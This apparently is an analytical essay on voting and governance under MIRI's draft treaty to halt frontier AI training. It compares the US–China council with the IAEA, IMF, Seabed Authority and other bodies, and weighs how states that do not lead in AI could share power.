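Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the November summit that all countries should have the chance to develop, test and use AI as they choose, Xinhua reports. Under MIRI's draft, Kenyans could use and test existing models at a centre in Nairobi and, with permission, build smaller ones, but the United States and China would still set most of the terms.

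## Seats and votes for states that do not lead in AI

MIRI's draft puts only the United States and China on the Executive Council, the coalition's governing body, so those two would set most of the terms. A country such as Kenya could join the halt, admit inspectors and receive a generous share of permitted AI tools without having a vote.

### What two governments would decide

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the council would set overall policy, adopt the budget and approve challenge inspections. It would also appoint the Director-General, who runs the coalition's technical body, for up to two four-year terms, and could recall that person at any time. The technical body would propose changes to the training limit and to the list of restricted research, but either founder could veto them. In an emergency the Director-General could change the limit at once, but the change would lapse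 after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The council could even amend the agreement. It would have to send every member the proposed amendment with an explanation, but the amendment would take effect as soon as the council's own members agreed. Scher and colleagues write in their notes that such revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but the agreement itself doesn't require it. A member that disliked an amendment could avoid it only by leaving, and would then lose its large chip clusters. By contrast, an amendment to the nonproliferation treaty binds only the countries that ratify it.

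Scher and colleagues keep the council small partly because no halt would work without both countries. They also want the coalition to change its rules quickly as AI changes, which is easier when fewer governments have to agree. They argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure. This is plausible, since two rivals are unlikely to loosen the limits casually.

Other states could join the council later if they had "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". That would favour the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, over Kenya, even if an AI disaster would hurt Kenyans badly. Each new member would also get a veto, so the founders would have good reason to admit very few.

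The other members could request inspections and propose amendments, but the council could reject either. They could attend a review conference every three years, and the council might invite some of them to its debates. According to MIRI, every member would also have representatives in the division that decides which research to restrict. This is a real role, although either founder could veto the division's decisions.

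Any member could file a complaint against another, including for misuse of force. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer didn't settle the matter, the complaint would go to the Executive Council. So if Brazil accused the United States, the United States would help judge its own case and could block a verdict.

### How other institutions share votes

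Scher and colleagues' council is much closer to the commission that oversaw New START, the expired treaty on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, than to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which they say it emulates. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how American and Russian officials made all the commission's decisions by consensus. No other country needed a vote, because the treaty limited only those two countries' weapons. The commission also could not work unless both countries attended. By January 2023 it had not met since October 2021, and Russia suspended its part in the treaty the next month.

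The IAEA's board has 35 members. Under its statute, the outgoing board reserves seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. The statute also names eight regions, and if none of the ten is in a region, that region's most advanced country gets a reserved seat. Wasil and colleagues count 13 reserved seats. All the agency's members elect the other 22, mostly by region.

Each board member has one vote, and no country has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, so if everyone votes, the 22 elected members can pass them against all 13 technically advanced ones. The budget needs two-thirds, or 24 votes, so the 13 can block it by voting together. The whole membership must also approve the budget and the board's choice of Director General.

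Countries outside the nuclear elite had to fight for these seats. The first American draft, from 1955, proposed a board of 16 members, ten of them leading contributors of technology or nuclear material. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026), a history of the board based on the agency's archives, records the objections. Burma feared a "monopoly", and Denmark "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". India's delegate warned that if a few industrial countries dominated the board, the atomic age would bring "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it.

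India was one of 12 countries in the group that revised the draft, and it got some of what it wanted. The group raised the board to 23 members and adopted a list of regions close to India's own. India has held one of the reserved seats ever since, which may have made the system easier to accept. Belgium, then a major producer of uranium, argued that suppliers were entitled to seats because there would be no agency without them. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could make the same argument about chips.

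Later changes came faster for a powerful newcomer than for everyone else. Members agreed in 1984 to add a reserved seat for China, and the change took effect in 1990. In 1999 they agreed to enlarge the board, but by 2026 that amendment had still not come into force. The advanced countries are only partly to blame, since members have also disagreed about which region some countries belong to. Still, the delay suggests that a country should get its seat before it joins, because a promised reform may take decades.

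The International Monetary Fund allots most votes in proportion to each country's quota, the sum it subscribes, and divides the rest equally. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the total and China about 6 percent. Ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes cast, but a change in quotas needs 85 percent of the total, so the United States can block one alone. In 2010 members agreed to shift votes towards emerging economies, but the change did not take effect until 2016 because the US Congress took five years to approve it.

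The elected members of the UN Security Council have more power than people often assume. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto, so the five permanent members can't pass one without the votes of at least four of the ten elected members.

The International Seabed Authority, which governs mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters, divides its 36-member council by interest. Four seats go to large consumers of the minerals, four to large investors in seabed mining and four to countries that export the same minerals from mines on land. Each group of four forms a chamber, and the developing countries among the other 24 members form another. If the council can't reach consensus, an important decision needs two-thirds of the votes and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. Three large consumers can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support. A majority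 of the developing countries' chamber can also block a decision.

Governments adopted these chambers in 1994, largely to satisfy industrial countries that had stayed out, and reserved a seat for the world's largest economy. Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States never did. In April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters without going through the International Seabed Authority. A halt could likewise lose its most powerful member even if it offered that country every protection.

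These institutions show that countries will accept unequal votes. The IAEA had 178 members in 2024, and the International Monetary Fund has about 190. But unlike MIRI's draft, they all give other states some way to vote on rules that bind them. In that respect the draft is closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

### Raising or lowering the training limit

Suppose safety research has gone well and the technical body proposes raising the training limit a hundredfold, to 10²⁶ operations. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could approve the increase by themselves, and either could block it.

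If votes were allocated by computing power, as they are by financial contributions at the International Monetary Fund, the United States would have 72 percent, China about 10 percent and everyone else about 18 percent, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Under a double majority, the proposal would need the votes of most of the leading states and most of the others. The table covers a hypothetical case in which only the United States and China count as leading, 150 other countries have joined and every member votes.

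| Rule | Who can pass a change | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-member consensus | The United States and China together | Either of them |
| Votes by computing power, simple majority | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| Votes by computing power, 85 percent needed | The United States and China with others holding 3 percent, or the United States without China if others holding 13 percent agree | The United States alone, China with others holding more than 5 percent, or all the others together |
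| Double majority | The United States and China with 76 of the other 150 | Either of them, or 75 of the others |

China would not accept votes weighted by computing power, since even under the 85 percent rule other countries could outvote it. Weighting votes this way would also reward countries for buying more chips, which is an odd incentive for a halt. Non-leading states would do a little better under the 85 percent rule than under MIRI's draft, but without China's help they could block a change only if nearly all of them voted together.

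A double majority would let the founders keep their power to block a change and would give the other members, as a group, the same power. The other members have a good claim to it when the proposal is to loosen the limit. Under the assumptions used earlier, India's 38,000 chips would need about two and a half months for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and the 1,000 chips in Kenya's hypothetical centre would need almost eight years. Kenya would therefore gain little from the higher limit, but Kenyans would suffer with everyone else if the two founders were wrong about the danger.

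Advocates of a halt sometimes fear that giving many countries a vote would loosen the limits, because most governments want more AI, as the New Delhi declaration suggests. If each country had one vote, those governments could outvote the two founding superpowers, even if both were frightened of AI. A double majority would prevent this, because loosening the limits would also require both founders to agree.

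The advocates' worry is stronger when the limit needs to be lowered. Suppose a new training method makes runs at 10²⁴ operations three times as effective, and the Director-General cuts the limit to a third. Under MIRI's draft, the cut would lapse after 30 days if China suspected an American trick and refused to approve the change. A double majority would make this worse, because 75 other countries could also refuse.

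Drafters could make the limit harder to raise than to cut. Raising it would require the double majority, while an emergency cut by the technical body would last for, say, a year unless a double majority voted to end it sooner. Followers might fear that the body would keep cutting the limit to hold them back, so they would need a say in who runs it, and the founders would have to obey the cuts too.

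Someone would also have to decide which countries count as leading. If only the United States and China do, a majority of the leading group requires both. If Britain and France joined them, three votes would be enough, and the three Western governments could outvote China. China would want the group kept at two or an explicit veto, and India might object to being grouped with Fiji among the states that do not lead.

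### Which powers could be shared

Founders could share several powers without making a secret training run any easier. They could let all members approve the Director-General, as the IAEA does. They could also share control of the regular budget and any money for AI access, using the same double majority as the ozone treaty's fund. Because the founders would be paying for the regular budget, they would want a veto over its size, and a double majority would give them one.

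States that do not lead in AI could also safely share in deciding appeals. If inspectors refused permission for a Swahili model of 10²³ operations, its developers could appeal to a panel of scientists from several regions. The run would not start unless the panel agreed, so a slow appeal would delay the run but add no danger. The panel would need members who could judge whether the training methods were safe, and American and Chinese inspectors might resent being overruled. But a government that knew it could appeal would have less reason to suspect the inspectors of protecting their own countries' companies.

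Members could also help choose inspectors. Under MIRI's draft, both the country that requests a challenge inspection and the country being inspected must approve the team. The founders could also require each team to include someone from a non-leading state, chosen from a list of people who have passed a security check. This would be harder at military sites, where including another nationality adds a possible source of leaks.

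The case for a small group is strongest where speed or secrecy matters. Intelligence agencies won't tell 150 governments how they found a hidden data centre, and a whistleblower would be in danger if many officials knew their name. If a large assembly had to debate whether to seize a chip cluster, the owner would have time to move it.

Wasil and colleagues' account of Iran gives some support to the worry about delay. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, but the IAEA's board did not report the country to the Security Council until 2006. An AI developer could complete several large training runs in that time. But part of the delay came from European governments' attempts to negotiate with Iran, so a smaller board might have waited too.

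Scher and colleagues took their challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members elect a council of 41. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council, or 31 members, vote against it within 12 hours. Under MIRI's draft, an inspection goes ahead only if it is approved. The convention's rule is faster and stops any single power from blocking an inspection of itself, but it has not been tested, as nobody requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

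Consensus among many countries would be the worst arrangement for enforcement. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology, operates by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the group's control lists. Instead of asking for consensus, critics of a two-member council could accept a small group for emergencies if a wider one reviewed its decisions afterwards and could make it compensate a country it had wrongly punished.

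The decision to end the halt is the most important one to share, and it isn't urgent. Under MIRI's draft, the founders could keep the halt going after the danger had passed, or agree to end it while most of the world still thought superintelligence would be fatal. A double majority would stop them from ending the halt without wider support, but either founder could still refuse to end it. Drafters could therefore require the founders to publish their reasons and let independent scientists say whether the agreed conditions had been met. Even then, a founder that wanted to resume development could give notice and leave, and a state like Kenya could do very little to stop it.

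### Voice without a vote at the United Nations

Every country already has a voice in two UN bodies that the General Assembly created in 2025, but neither can set a limit on training. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss it.

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel also warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Both points support the case for a halt, and governments in Beijing or Brasília would find them harder to dismiss from a UN panel than from an American nonprofit.

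The panel would be an obvious candidate to judge whether it was safe to end a halt, but that role could damage it. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. If the panel's finding could restart such a valuable industry, governments would try much harder to influence who sat on it. It might be safer to have a separate group of scientists make the judgment and limit the panel to publishing the evidence.

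The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July. Its co-chairs reported afterwards that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The co-chairs are supposed to get governments to agree on "common understandings" before a UN review that September. Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people, will therefore help run the main global discussion of AI, though it won't be able to make any other country do anything.

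Governments' interest in AI has grown. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 a year earlier. The Security Council also discussed AI that month, but a former OECD official complains in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* that the invited speakers were the heads of AI companies and Bengio, and that nobody from the Global South spoke except on behalf of a member government.

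Some states that do not lead in AI now want a stronger international institution. On 21 September, 22 leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks UN members to explore a body that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI passes certain thresholds. Its signatories include the leaders of Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Germany. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister compared the proposed body to the IAEA. In November, Guterres urged governments to agree on a framework with independent oversight by next year, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times).

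The leaders' call for global oversight of frontier AI doesn't mention a halt or specify who would vote. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed, and neither had India or Brazil. The signatories could set up an oversight body themselves and give every member an equal vote, but it couldn't inspect American and Chinese data centres unless those governments agreed.
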